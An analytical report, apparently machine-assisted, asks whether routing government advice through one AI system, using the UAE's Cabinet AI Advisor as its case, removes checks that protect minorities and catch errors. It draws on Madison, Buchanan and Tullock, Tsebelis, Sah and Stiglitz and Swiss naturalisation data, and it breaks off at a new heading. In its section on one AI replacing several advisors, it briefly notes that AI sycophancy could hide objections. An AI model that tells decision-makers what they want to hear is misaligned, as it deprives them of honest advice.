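# Does Consolidating Decisions in One AI Advisor Remove Protective Deliberative Friction?

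## What is deliberative friction, and how could one AI advisor replace it?

Deliberative friction is the delay, argument, approval steps and possible refusals between a proposal and its execution. Two-chamber legislatures, cabinets, courts, company boards and hospital committees all produce it, because in each of them somebody has to wait for somebody else. Defenders of these arrangements say they catch mistakes and protect people who would lose a straight vote, while critics say they mostly waste time. Artificial intelligence has made the dispute a practical one, since one system can now supply in minutes the analysis that a government used to gather from many offices. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, is an unusually explicit case.

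### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the federal cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council beneath it, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, its purpose was to support decisions, analyse them in real time, give technical advice and make policy more efficient. The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), an opinion article that welcomed the plan, described the system as a non-voting member, so on paper it can neither pass nor block a measure. Its importance would come from the same system advising every federal board.

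In April 2026, the government also set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one request at a time. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted it. This gives ministers a reason not to ask for more time.

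The government also renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal entities and sends recommendations to the cabinet, so it is itself a checking stage. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* lists "faster execution" among the purposes of the council's review.

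On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisors. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and follow up on implementation around the clock. Their recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The National (2026) added that the system will connect new topics to past cabinet decisions and present a final recommendation on each subject. At the same meeting, ministers approved a second, AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions quickly. About two weeks later, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform. The National's *Sheikh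 Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported that AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes.

Legal limits came last, in a federal decree-law of December 2026 that bars AI systems from exercising the discretionary powers of federal entities but lets them analyse and recommend. According to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, the law requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, obliges entities to tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and keeps existing rights to object and seek review. It also lets entities use AI in their decisions without amending each statute. The cabinet will write the detailed regulations, so it is still unclear how much oversight the law will require in practice.

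Much else about the arrangement is unclear, including whether the board seats took effect on time. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*, which covers a cabinet meeting that reviewed the years 2006 to 2025, omits the new advisory member from its list of the government's AI milestones, but the member's seats were not due to take effect until January 2026. An undated official page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the system in the present tense as a member of all these boards. Dubai Media Office's account of the September launch does not name the developer or the underlying models, or explain how the Cabinet AI Advisor relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with AI assistance, treats the two as parts of one project, which is plausible,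 but the newsletter is weak evidence for it.

The official accounts also leave out whether anyone outside the cabinet will see the advice, how accurate it has been, and whether ministers have ever rejected it. It is unclear whether the 32 advisors run on one model or several. This matters because a single model may repeat the same mistake across all 32 advisors, even if each has its own instructions.

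In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), Emirati members of a national experts' programme said the advisor would support ministers without taking over decisions from humans. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, who works on AI policy and regulation, said AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

### What friction does

An example helps distinguish the functions that friction can serve. Suppose a housing ministry wants to stop payments to every household whose address differs between two government databases, because it thinks a mismatch indicates fraud.

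The simplest function of friction is delay. If two months pass between the proposal and the first stopped payment, the households can find out, a lawyer can prepare a challenge, and attention to the newspaper story about fraud that prompted the idea can fade. Delay gives other people time to act but prevents nothing by itself, and if nobody uses the time, it is only a drawback.

Another function is blocking. A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal, and a veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The finance ministry in the example might be a veto player, if it has to approve the new payment rules. Of all the functions, blocking most directly protects minority interests, meaning the interests of people who would lose a simple majority vote on the question, whether or not they are disadvantaged in other ways. Tenants in remote villages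 fit that definition, as do a few large landlords who face a new tax. The case against friction relies heavily on examples like the landlords.

Friction also brings out dissent and information that people have not yet shared. A regional housing officer may know that the mismatch is not a sign of fraud, because one database records rural addresses by plot number and the other by street. She has no veto, but she can still stop the mistake if someone asks her or if the procedure gives her a chance to speak up. Groups often waste such chances, for example through what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, in which a cohesive group suppresses its doubts in favour of agreement.

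Finally, the people who carry out orders can resist them. Caseworkers may decline to send the letters, report the scheme to an auditor, or work slowly. This check comes after all the formal approvals, so it is valuable when earlier checks have failed. It can also block legitimate orders, since a caseworker who dislikes the tenants can obstruct lawful payments in the same ways.

A government can lose one of these functions and keep the rest. The UAE has no political parties, and its prime minister announced the June 2025 changes with the president's approval. Few actors outside the ruling families can formally block the cabinet, so the friction an AI advisor could displace there is mostly in advice and administration. In a country with coalition governments and strong courts, more actors could block a decision, and the same software might change less.

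Friction counts as protective when the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of the delay, so the size of the harm matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government considers 100 proposals a year, 5 of which would each do 40 million dirhams of damage. A review stage catches 2 of the 5, saving 80 million, but delays all 100 proposals at a cost of 1 million each. It loses 20 million overall, so it is not protective. An AI system that did the review at a fifth of the delay cost, 20 million in all, but caught only 1 of the 5 would gain 20 million overall, making the weaker check the better one. If each bad proposal would do 400 million of damage, the order reverses, with the slow review worth 700 million and the fast one 380 million. These totals also leave out how the losses are distributed, since everyone shares the cost of delay but the damage may fall on a few hundred families.

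### Four changes that look alike

Announcements about AI in government often conflate several reforms that threaten different functions. The UAE has at least proposed a version of each.

| Change | Delay | Power to block | Dissent and unshared information | Refusal by those who carry out orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI replaces several advisors to one person | Shorter | Intact | Directly threatened | Intact |
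| The same AI advises many bodies | Little changed | Intact on paper, weaker as an error check | Directly threatened | Intact, unless staff rely on the same AI |
| AI makes the decision itself | Mostly gone | Gone, unless someone can suspend or reverse the result | Mostly gone | Gone if AI also executes |
| AI speeds up an unchanged process | Directly threatened | Intact, with less time to use it | Intact, with less time to speak | Intact, with less time to organise |

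A minister who used to hear from a lawyer, an economist and a regional official might now read one AI synthesis instead. Her advisors never had a veto, so replacing them barely changes who can block a decision. But she may lose the housing officer's knowledge of plot numbers, which no system can retrieve until someone records it. The Cabinet AI Advisor's approved list of inputs keeps out bad sources, but it also gives whoever approves the list some control over which objections can surface. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, could make this worse. Human advisors, however, also keep quiet, because they have careers to protect. Yasser Al Shehhi, another of the specialists in Al Bayan, argued that an AI system can trace how a transport policy affects the economy, infrastructure and sustainability together, which a transport ministry working alone might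 not do. A single advisor could therefore bring in more information than the group it replaces, at least where that information is already in writing.

The difficulty is different when many bodies keep their votes but consult one system. Multiple reviews protect against mistakes to the extent that reviewers make independent errors, which coincide no more often than chance would predict. Reviewers who rely on the same analysis tend to make correlated errors, which means they go wrong on the same cases and the second reviewer seldom catches the first one's mistakes. Under the June 2025 plan, a proposal could be reviewed by a federal entity's board, the ministerial council and then the cabinet, with all three consulting the same advisor. Some protection would remain, because a finance ministry that objects because the money comes out of its own budget will keep objecting whatever the shared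 analysis recommends. Both this arrangement and the single synthesis on a minister's desk are forms of consolidation, in which one AI system takes over advice or review that several people or bodies used to provide separately.

Letting AI decide is a larger step, and the UAE's own documents differ on it. The April 2026 framework refers to autonomous decision-making, while the December decree-law reserves discretion for human officials. The two are compatible if AI handles only decisions that apply a fixed rule. But that would still include the housing example, because the harmful choice there is the rule itself. Once ministers have adopted it, a machine can stop ten thousand payments without any caseworker having to agree. Mohammed Al Ketbi, a third specialist quoted by Al Bayan, expects government AI to move in this direction, from helping leaders make decisions to supporting and monitoring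 how those decisions are carried out.

Acceleration keeps every step but completes it faster, which leaves less time to object. The nearest example is probably the UAE's "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", which the cabinet approved in April 2025 at the session covered in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Middle East AI News describes law-making that is up to 70 percent faster as a design aim in one place and as a result already achieved in another, so it is safer to treat the figure as a target. Even if the figure is accurate, whether people lose protection depends on which steps are shortened. They lose none if drafters spend fewer weeks looking up old statutes and affected people still get their two months to respond, but if the time is taken from those two months, the remaining checks become mainly formalities.

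### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that consolidating advice or decisions in one AI system removes protective friction, so that minorities lose a defence and errors that somebody would have caught go through. The claim rests on an older belief in the value of slow government. Gao writes that "Friction is a pillar of democracy" in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to a conversation with Schneier, a security technologist. Gao argues that AI magnifies existing power by removing practical obstacles that used to restrain authority.

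The strongest opposing view is that AI does remove friction, but most of that friction was not protective. Much of it is waste. The UAE's policy of collecting data from citizens once and sharing it securely between agencies removes a burden that few people would defend. Some friction also excludes people. Gao concedes that language barriers shut citizens out of political debate and public services, and that machine translation of the kind the European Union uses for its 24 official languages lowers them. The most serious objection is that friction protects privilege. A veto preserves the status quo, including any harm it already does to a minority. Using a veto point also takes lawyers, contacts or a formal role in the decision, which the people most in need of protection often lack.

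The claim would be supported if minorities fare better, or serious errors are rarer, where proposals must pass more independent checks and conditions are otherwise similar. Cases in which an automated replacement let through a type of mistake that a human reviewer used to catch would also support it, as would experiments in which people with the same AI advisor make the same mistakes. The rival view would be supported if extra reviews seldom change a decision, if longer deliberation is no more accurate, or if an AI reviewer catches as many mistakes in less time. Records of who has used vetoes, and against whom, are the most direct evidence on the charge of privilege. A finding that AI made a government faster would support neither view, since both sides expect it.

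Some of the evidence will be biased toward showing that friction protects. When a policy ends in disaster, investigators look for a missing check and usually find one. They rarely look for missing checks after a success, and when a committee blocks a good reform, the people the reform would have helped are hard to identify.

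## How are veto points and extra reviews supposed to protect people?

### Madison's second chamber

A well-known argument for a second check on lawmakers comes from the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. In February 1788, James Madison defended the proposed Senate to New York readers in *The Federalist 62*. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but scholars generally attribute it to Madison.) Under the draft constitution, a law needed a majority in both the House, where seats were allotted by population, and the Senate, where every state had an equal vote.

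Madison argued that a second assembly protects people from betrayal because a faction would have to corrupt both. He wrote that this "doubles the security to the people", which understates the effect if the chambers are independent. If a faction has a one in ten chance of capturing either chamber, its chance of capturing both is then one in a hundred. But if winning one chamber always means winning the other, the chance stays at one in ten and the second chamber adds no protection. Madison thought collusion would be less likely the more the two bodies differed, so he wanted them to differ in every way that still let them work together.

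He also expected honest mistakes. He blamed the blunders of American governments mostly on "the heads rather than the hearts" of those responsible, citing the many laws that only repealed, explained or amended earlier ones. Longer terms, he thought, would give senators time to learn the work. He also argued that frequent changes in the law reward the few who have the money and wit to follow them, at everyone else's expense. This is a reason to change laws slowly whatever they contain, and it applies to acceleration. A government that revised its rules every week could favour firms with compliance departments even if every revision were an improvement, unless ordinary people had equally good help in keeping up.

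In *The Federalist 63*, published a few days later, Madison argued that a senate could protect the people from their own "temporary errors and delusions" by delaying a rash measure until they had thought again. His example was Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. He expected the public's settled opinion to win in the end, so the delay would help only if the mood passed in time. He conceded that people in a large country might believe false stories for longer.

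Madison admitted that the double requirement could do harm as well as good, and that extra protection for small states would make more sense if those states shared interests that the others did not. He accepted the risk because he thought American governments made too many laws. Opponents feared that senators with six-year terms would turn into an aristocracy, and he answered that the senators would first have to corrupt the state legislatures, the House and the people. That is a good answer to the fear that a senate will seize power, but it does not help someone who needs a law that the senate refuses to pass.

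### How many people should have to agree?

Madison had no method for deciding how much checking is enough. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock supplied one in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which treats the choice of a voting rule as a problem of keeping two costs down.

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* sets out a method for choosing how many people must agree to a decision, based on two costs. The external cost is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against her interests. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. If any resident could order repairs to his own street at the town's expense, everyone would order too many, because each would enjoy the whole repair and pay a small part of the bill. The external cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity because nobody would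 consent to her own loss. The other cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, which rises as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Let *k* be the share of the group that must agree, let the expected harm be 100(1 − *k*)², and let the cost of agreement be *ck*², where *c* measures how expensive it is to reach agreement. The sum is lowest where a slightly larger *k* would save exactly as much harm as it added in agreement costs:

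200(1 − *k*) = 2*ck*, so *k* = 100/(100 + *c*).

If *c* is 100, the best required share is 0.5, and harm and bargaining each contribute 25 to a total of 50. Suppose a new technology cuts *c* to 25. If a group keeps its old rule, its total falls to 31.25, entirely because agreement is quicker. If it raises the required share to the new best value of 0.8, the total falls to 20, and the harm to outvoted people falls from 25 to 4.

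When deliberation takes less time and effort, there is more reason to require wider agreement. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. A government that uses AI to shorten its consultations uses all the time it saves to decide faster, but their model implies that it should use some of that time to consult more people.

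This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the most important for AI is that the same people can now reach agreement with less time and effort. Requiring fewer people to agree also reduces bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock point out that if decision costs were all that mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. When one AI synthesis replaces discussions with eight offices, decision costs fall partly because the eight offices no longer have to agree. In the example, that amounts to choosing a lower *k*, with more expected harm, while *c* may not have changed at all. Software that helps the eight offices understand one another's objections and draft a compromise would lower *c*. The two uses of AI could save the same amount of time but would have opposite effects on people who have no part in the decision.

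The model also assumes that the technology can reduce the main difficulty of reaching agreement. Near unanimity, much of that difficulty is strategic. When everyone's consent is necessary, each person can hold out for most of the gains, and the others cannot seek a more reasonable person's consent instead. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with zoning rules under which 20 percent of nearby owners can block an exception. A stubborn owner has much less leverage under such a rule than under unanimity, because he may not find enough others to join his protest. An AI system can summarise documents overnight, but that does not remove anyone's reason to hold out. If 60 of the 100 units of *c* were strategic and AI eliminated all the rest, the best share would rise from 0.5 to only about 0.63.

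The harm must also stay the same. If AI improved the proposals too, so that the 100 in the harm formula fell to 25 along with *c*, the best share would stay at 0.5. If AI let a government apply each decision to many more people at once, the expected harm would grow and the best share would be higher.

The last assumption, that people choosing the rule don't know which side they will be on in future votes, matters most for minorities. It implies that each person expects to lose about as often as the others. Buchanan and Tullock write that their analysis has "little relevance" to a society split into lasting racial, religious or class blocs of which one is already dominant. A member of a permanent minority might put the harm at 400 where others put it at 100, and with *c* at 100 she would want a share of 0.8. A member of the permanent majority, who expects no harm from the group's decisions,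 would want the least demanding rule available. No single rule is best for both, and the majority is in a position to choose. Easier deliberation would let such a majority consult more widely but would not give it a new reason to do so.

### Whose agreement counts?

Buchanan and Tullock's curves depend only on how many people must agree. The political scientist George Tsebelis built his theory around who those people are. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) starts from what each veto player wants and where the status quo lies, then works out which changes they would all accept. The fewer such changes there are, the more stable the policy.

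The method is easiest to follow when the policy is a single number. Suppose the housing ministry that wants to stop payments to households with mismatched addresses is arguing with the finance ministry over how many days' notice a household must get. The current rule is 60 days. The finance ministry wants 10, and the housing ministry, after some complaints, wants 45. Each accepts any number closer to its ideal than 60 is. The finance ministry therefore accepts anything below 60. The housing ministry's ideal is 15 days from the current rule, so it accepts anything between 30 and 60. Any change that both accept is between 30 and 60 days, so households are sure of at least 30 days' notice.

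If a digital ministry that would like 20 days also gets a veto, the range stays between 30 and 60 days, because the ministry accepts anything below 60. The process now requires three approvals instead of two and takes longer, but the households are no safer.

A veto player whose position lies among those of the others adds no protection, wherever the status quo is. Tsebelis calls this absorption. When positions lie on a line, anyone who prefers a proposal to the status quo must be on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the finance and housing ministries are both on that side, so is anyone between them. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) proves the same for policies with many dimensions, using a dividing plane in place of the midpoint.

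A tenants' ombudsman with a veto and an ideal of 55 days would accept only numbers between 50 and 60, so notice could not fall below 50. If her ideal were 70 days, she would reject any cut, and the ministries would reject any increase. A single dissimilar veto player can thus protect more than several similar ones. Tsebelis quotes Madison, who made a less exact version of this point about legislative chambers that differ from each other. In France, when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its government ordinances, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws. A president from the majority's own side would have had the same right but, on Tsebelis's account, would have made no difference. According to *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, by Hönnige, Engst and colleagues, Tsebelis similarly holds that constitutional courts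 formally have a veto but that other veto players always absorb them.

Absorption weakens the claim that a shared AI adviser removes protection when the reviewing bodies already want much the same thing. Under the UAE's June 2025 plan, three bodies with the same AI adviser could review a proposal in turn. If their members already largely agree, three approvals restrain policy little more than one would, so the adviser has little blocking power to remove. Where the bodies differ, a shared adviser could reduce protection without changing anyone's formal rights. For example, if the AI's analysis persuades the housing ministry that 25 days' notice is plenty, the ministry keeps its veto but now accepts anything below 60, and the guaranteed 30 days disappear. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the analysis was right.

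The order of moves also matters. Tsebelis calls a veto player the agenda setter if it makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. With only the two original ministries, the finance ministry would use that role to propose just over 30 days, the lowest number the housing ministry would accept, while the housing ministry would propose 45. Once the ombudsman with an ideal of 55 has a veto, either ministry would propose just over 50, so it hardly matters who drafts the proposal. An AI system that writes the recommendation on each item has no vote, but it could have some of the agenda setter's influence, especially where few veto players with different preferences remain.

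Tsebelis argues that when vetoes keep elected politicians from changing policy, governments in parliamentary systems fall more often, and judges and bureaucrats gain independence and may set policy themselves. A veto can therefore move a decision to officials whom voters cannot easily remove.

### What does a second reviewer catch?

The housing officer who knows why the addresses differ may want exactly what her minister wants. In Tsebelis's model, she would then be absorbed even if she had a veto. Yet she can still prevent a disaster, because she knows something the minister does not. To explain how reviewers protect against mistakes, we need a different model, in which they share a goal but sometimes misjudge what serves it.

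*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), compares two ways of organising fallible people who judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone. People make the same sort of mistakes in both, but the structures combine the mistakes differently.

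Suppose each reviewer passes 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones, and reviewers make errors independently. If two reviewers must both approve, the rates multiply, so 64 percent of good proposals pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 percent of bad ones do (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it. The table also includes three-person panels.

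| Who must approve | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% |

A second compulsory approval stops most of the bad proposals that got past the first reviewer, but it also stops a fifth of the good ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. With 50 good and 50 bad proposals, the second approval stops 10.5 more bad ones and loses 8 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad proposal does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one does good. With 95 good and 5 bad, it stops about one more bad proposal and loses 15 good ones, so a bad proposal would have to do more than 14 times as much harm as a good one does good to justify it. Madison's view that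 his country made too many laws was, in effect, a guess about how common and how harmful bad proposals were.

Each additional required approval stops fewer bad proposals for every good one it blocks. A third reviewer with a veto stops another 6.3 percent of bad proposals but also blocks another 12.8 percent of good ones. If two of the three reviewers can decide instead, the panel passes more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer would, though it takes more of the reviewers' time. The same arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem on the accuracy of majorities. Adding vetoes among equally good reviewers reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a government that wants fewer mistakes may do better to add reviewers who decide by majority.

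Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, accounted for the cost of each evaluation when working out the best committee size and level of consensus. If AI makes evaluations cheaper, more of them become worthwhile, which agrees with the lesson from Buchanan and Tullock. The number worth adding is still limited, because vetoes also block good proposals and cheaper evaluation does not reduce that loss.

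In the model, a single AI reviewer that passed 75 percent of good proposals and 8 percent of bad ones would beat the pair of human reviewers on both counts. Nothing in the theory makes two reviewers inherently better than one. The pair's figures also hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If both relied on the same faulty analysis, the share of bad proposals that pass would rise from 9 percent back towards 30 percent.

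Repeated submissions can also weaken a review. An official who dislikes an AI reviewer's answer can reword the proposal and resubmit it within a minute. If each attempt got an independent verdict at the rates above, about 66 percent of bad proposals would pass within three attempts. The compulsory check would then work as a polyarchy, even though no rule had changed. People can also try several human reviewers, but that takes longer and someone may remember the first refusal.

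The model leaves out conflicts of interest because it assumes that everyone with full information would agree on which proposals are bad. A tax that pleases 80 percent of a country and ruins 5 percent may involve no mistake. Better reviewers would approve it more reliably. To block it, the 5 percent would need a veto player who shares their interests.

### What if the status quo is the harm?

This section has so far treated inaction as safe. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, the expected harm is zero when everyone must consent, because a person can refuse whatever would hurt her. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that she may already be suffering from something the group has failed to stop. A unanimity rule then lets anyone who benefits from that harm veto a decision to end it.

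Buchanan and Tullock recognised this. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) notes that in his trade-off, easier rules also make it less likely that opponents can block what a person favours. The book counts the value of agreements never reached among the costs of decision-making, but shorter meetings do not reduce this part of the cost. In the example with *c* at 25, adding 75*k*² for the harm from blocked reforms lowers the best share from 0.8 back to 0.5. Even if talk took no time or effort, bare majority rule would be the best choice if the harm from inaction were as large as the harm from action (100*k*² against 100(1 − *k*)²). The recommendation of wider agreement therefore also assumes that people lose more from what a group does than from what it leaves undone.

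One of the book's own examples shows how much the starting point matters. A factory's smoke pollutes the air over nearby homes. *The Rule of Unanimity* suggests that the government tax the homeowners and use the money to compensate the factory for installing a smoke-abatement machine. Everyone would end up better off, so the scheme could pass unanimously. But the people breathing the smoke have to pay to stop it, because the factory was there first and has a veto.

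Anthony McGann, another political scientist, argued that majority rule can protect minorities better than supermajority rules do. Suppose three of five equal-sized groups have passed a law that hurts the other two. Under majority rule, the two losing groups need one ally to repeal it, and they can try to win over one of the three with a better offer. If repeal takes 80 percent, they need two allies. An 80 percent rule would have helped them block the law, but it makes the law harder to repeal once passed. Like the argument in *The Calculus of Consent*, McGann's is weak where alliances don't shift. A minority that no other group will join can't win a majority vote or count on a place in the next coalition.

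Supermajority rules also face the objection that they treat voters unequally. The economist Anthony Downs, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, pointed out that any threshold above a simple majority gives each member of a blocking minority more weight than each member of the majority. That inequality might be acceptable if it protected vulnerable people, but the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg doubts that supermajority rules single them out. A threshold works equally well for landlords and tenants, and the people who can assemble a blocking vote are often those who already have power.

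Tsebelis declines to take sides because he thinks stability is good when the status quo is good. Many veto players help preserve established civil rights, but they would equally help preserve the privileges of a small ruling minority, such as the one in apartheid South Africa. He also quotes the Roman historian Livy on the tribunes, who represented the common people and could veto official acts. Livy wrote that the tribunes could protest by their veto, but that the people would never have an equal share in government until they could hold executive power themselves. Madison had used the same tribunes as proof that the people's representatives usually overpower a senate. Both accounts can be right if the tribunes gained power by winning offices and laws as well as by using their veto.

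The best reply to the objection is to concede that vetoes do not protect minorities in general, and to defend them only where the threatened loss is severe and hard to undo. A blocking minority cannot raise taxes or stop anyone's payments. It can only keep things as they are, which is usually less dangerous in such cases. A family that loses its home because a payment stopped may not get it back when the government corrects the database, whereas a useful reform that fails this year can often pass next year. Buchanan and Tullock similarly wanted near-unanimity for decisions that strip people of established rights, and easier rules for ordinary government business.

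I find no way to extend this reply to people whom existing arrangements already harm.

On this reply, people who need a reform must rely on ordinary politics, or on a court that can order changes as well as forbid them. A delay harms them less than a veto does, because a reform delayed by six months still happens.

In the housing example, each approval the ministry needs before adopting its address rule is a chance to protect the households. Once the rule is in force and software applies it, a household that wants it repealed needs the same approvals. If AI shortens the process for adopting a rule but not for repealing one, the households lose some of that protection while repeal remains as difficult as before.

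## Do veto points protect minorities in practice?

Whether a check helps a minority should depend on who controls it and on what happens if nobody acts. Some of the best evidence on both comes from Switzerland, where court rulings forced hundreds of municipalities to change who voted on citizenship applications.

### Swiss citizenship votes

In the years before and after those rulings, an immigrant could apply for a Swiss passport after at least 12 years in the country. Federal and cantonal authorities checked her background, the municipality interviewed her, and a final vote took place three to five years after she applied. In the early 1990s, local citizens cast that vote in about 79 percent of municipalities, mostly by raising their hands at an assembly and in a few places by secret ballot. Elected councils decided in nearly all the others.

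In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give a reason, and voters in a secret ballot do not give one. A second ruling in 2004 and new cantonal laws then pushed citizens' assemblies to give up these decisions too. About 600 municipalities transferred the decisions to their councils.

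Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, used data on about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009 to compare naturalization rates in each municipality before and after it switched from popular votes to decisions by elected councils. Under popular votes, about 2 percent of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 44 to 79 percent). They estimate that about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years without the switch.

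People whose cases came up just after the switch had applied years earlier, so they could not have timed their applications to benefit from it. Approvals in the municipalities that switched had followed no unusual trend in the previous five years. Naturalisations of people married to Swiss citizens, which a federal office decides, did not change after the switch. These checks make it hard to attribute the rise in approvals to a general change in attitudes to immigration.

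Hainmueller and Hangartner think councils approved more people because councillors had to justify rejections publicly and a court could review their reasons. The law banned rejection on grounds of origin or religion under both systems, but nobody could enforce the ban against voters who decided by a show of hands. Their earlier paper, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), found that country of origin affected referendum results more than anything else about an applicant. People from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40 percent more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

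Those applicants gained most from the switch. Approvals also rose most where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong, and hardly at all where it was weak. If councillors were simply more liberal than their voters, the rise should have been similar everywhere. The party's share of council seats closely tracked its share of the vote, which is evidence against a wider gap between councillors and voters in the most hostile places.

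The evidence from appeals is weaker. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, a council that lost many appeals one year had a naturalisation rate about 40 percent higher the next, while failed appeals made no difference. Hainmueller and Hangartner found no such increase in municipalities where citizens still voted, but that sample had only 35 municipalities, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among councils.

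The applicants whom voters rejected had already waited for years, so slowness did not protect them. Discussion also seems to have helped them little, since the switch raised approvals by 72 percent where assemblies had been able to discuss applicants, only slightly less than the 80 percent where voters had used secret ballots. The study did not vary the length of the procedure, so it cannot show that delay never helps. It also cannot separate the effects of the duty to give reasons and the threat of review, because councillors faced both.

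The case also shows that the number of checks can be a misleading measure of protection. An applicant needs approval, so every extra body that can refuse her makes citizenship less likely, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. An appeal gives her a second chance after a refusal, so the friction that protected applicants here was a check on the people who held the veto.

AI could weaken this protection even if everyone keeps the right to appeal. Councillors presumably held back partly because it was hard to find a respectable reason to reject a well-qualified applicant. If software can draft one in seconds, a court has to work out whether the stated reason was the real one, which is harder than noticing that a reason is missing.

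### Who speaks when everyone must agree

A veto may also help people before they use it, because others have to listen to anyone whose agreement they need. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested this in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* with 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group zero to five women and either majority rule or unanimity. Group members had to decide how to divide money they would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot.

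An equal share of the conversation would be 20 percent each. The table shows the share the average woman and the average man took.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: woman | Majority rule: man | Unanimity: woman | Unanimity: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

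Unanimity helped women who were outnumbered. In groups of five, a woman alone with four men spoke far less than each of them did under majority rule, but nearly as much under unanimity. With three women, the rule made little difference, and men spoke more under both rules. With four women, unanimity left the women worse off, because the lone man took almost 29 percent of the conversation. Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that unanimity encourages whoever is in the minority, and that men used this encouragement to speak well beyond an equal share.

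Influence followed a similar pattern. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied in 4 of 16 groups (25 percent) under unanimity and 2 of 16 (13 percent) under majority rule, so the difference is suggestive at best. If influence had matched women's share of the members, the figure would have been a little under 30 percent. Where women outnumbered men, a woman came first in 73 percent of groups under majority rule and 53 percent under unanimity, compared with about 70 percent if influence had matched their share.

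In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant studied interruptions in the same kind of experiment. Under majority rule, outnumbered women received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and both they and others saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, they received more positive interruptions than negative ones.

These results concern how much people spoke. Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately did not study whose preferences won, and a person can speak for her full share of the time and still lose the argument. All the participants were white Americans who did not know each other, and each combination of decision rule and group makeup had only six to ten groups. But the gap in speaking remained after the researchers controlled for people's views on redistribution, so the experiment still identifies a benefit that Tsebelis's model leaves out. A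 veto can bring out a quiet member's knowledge even if she wants the same outcome as everyone else. An AI mediator could also invite her to speak, but the others would not need her agreement.

### Civil rights on the ballot

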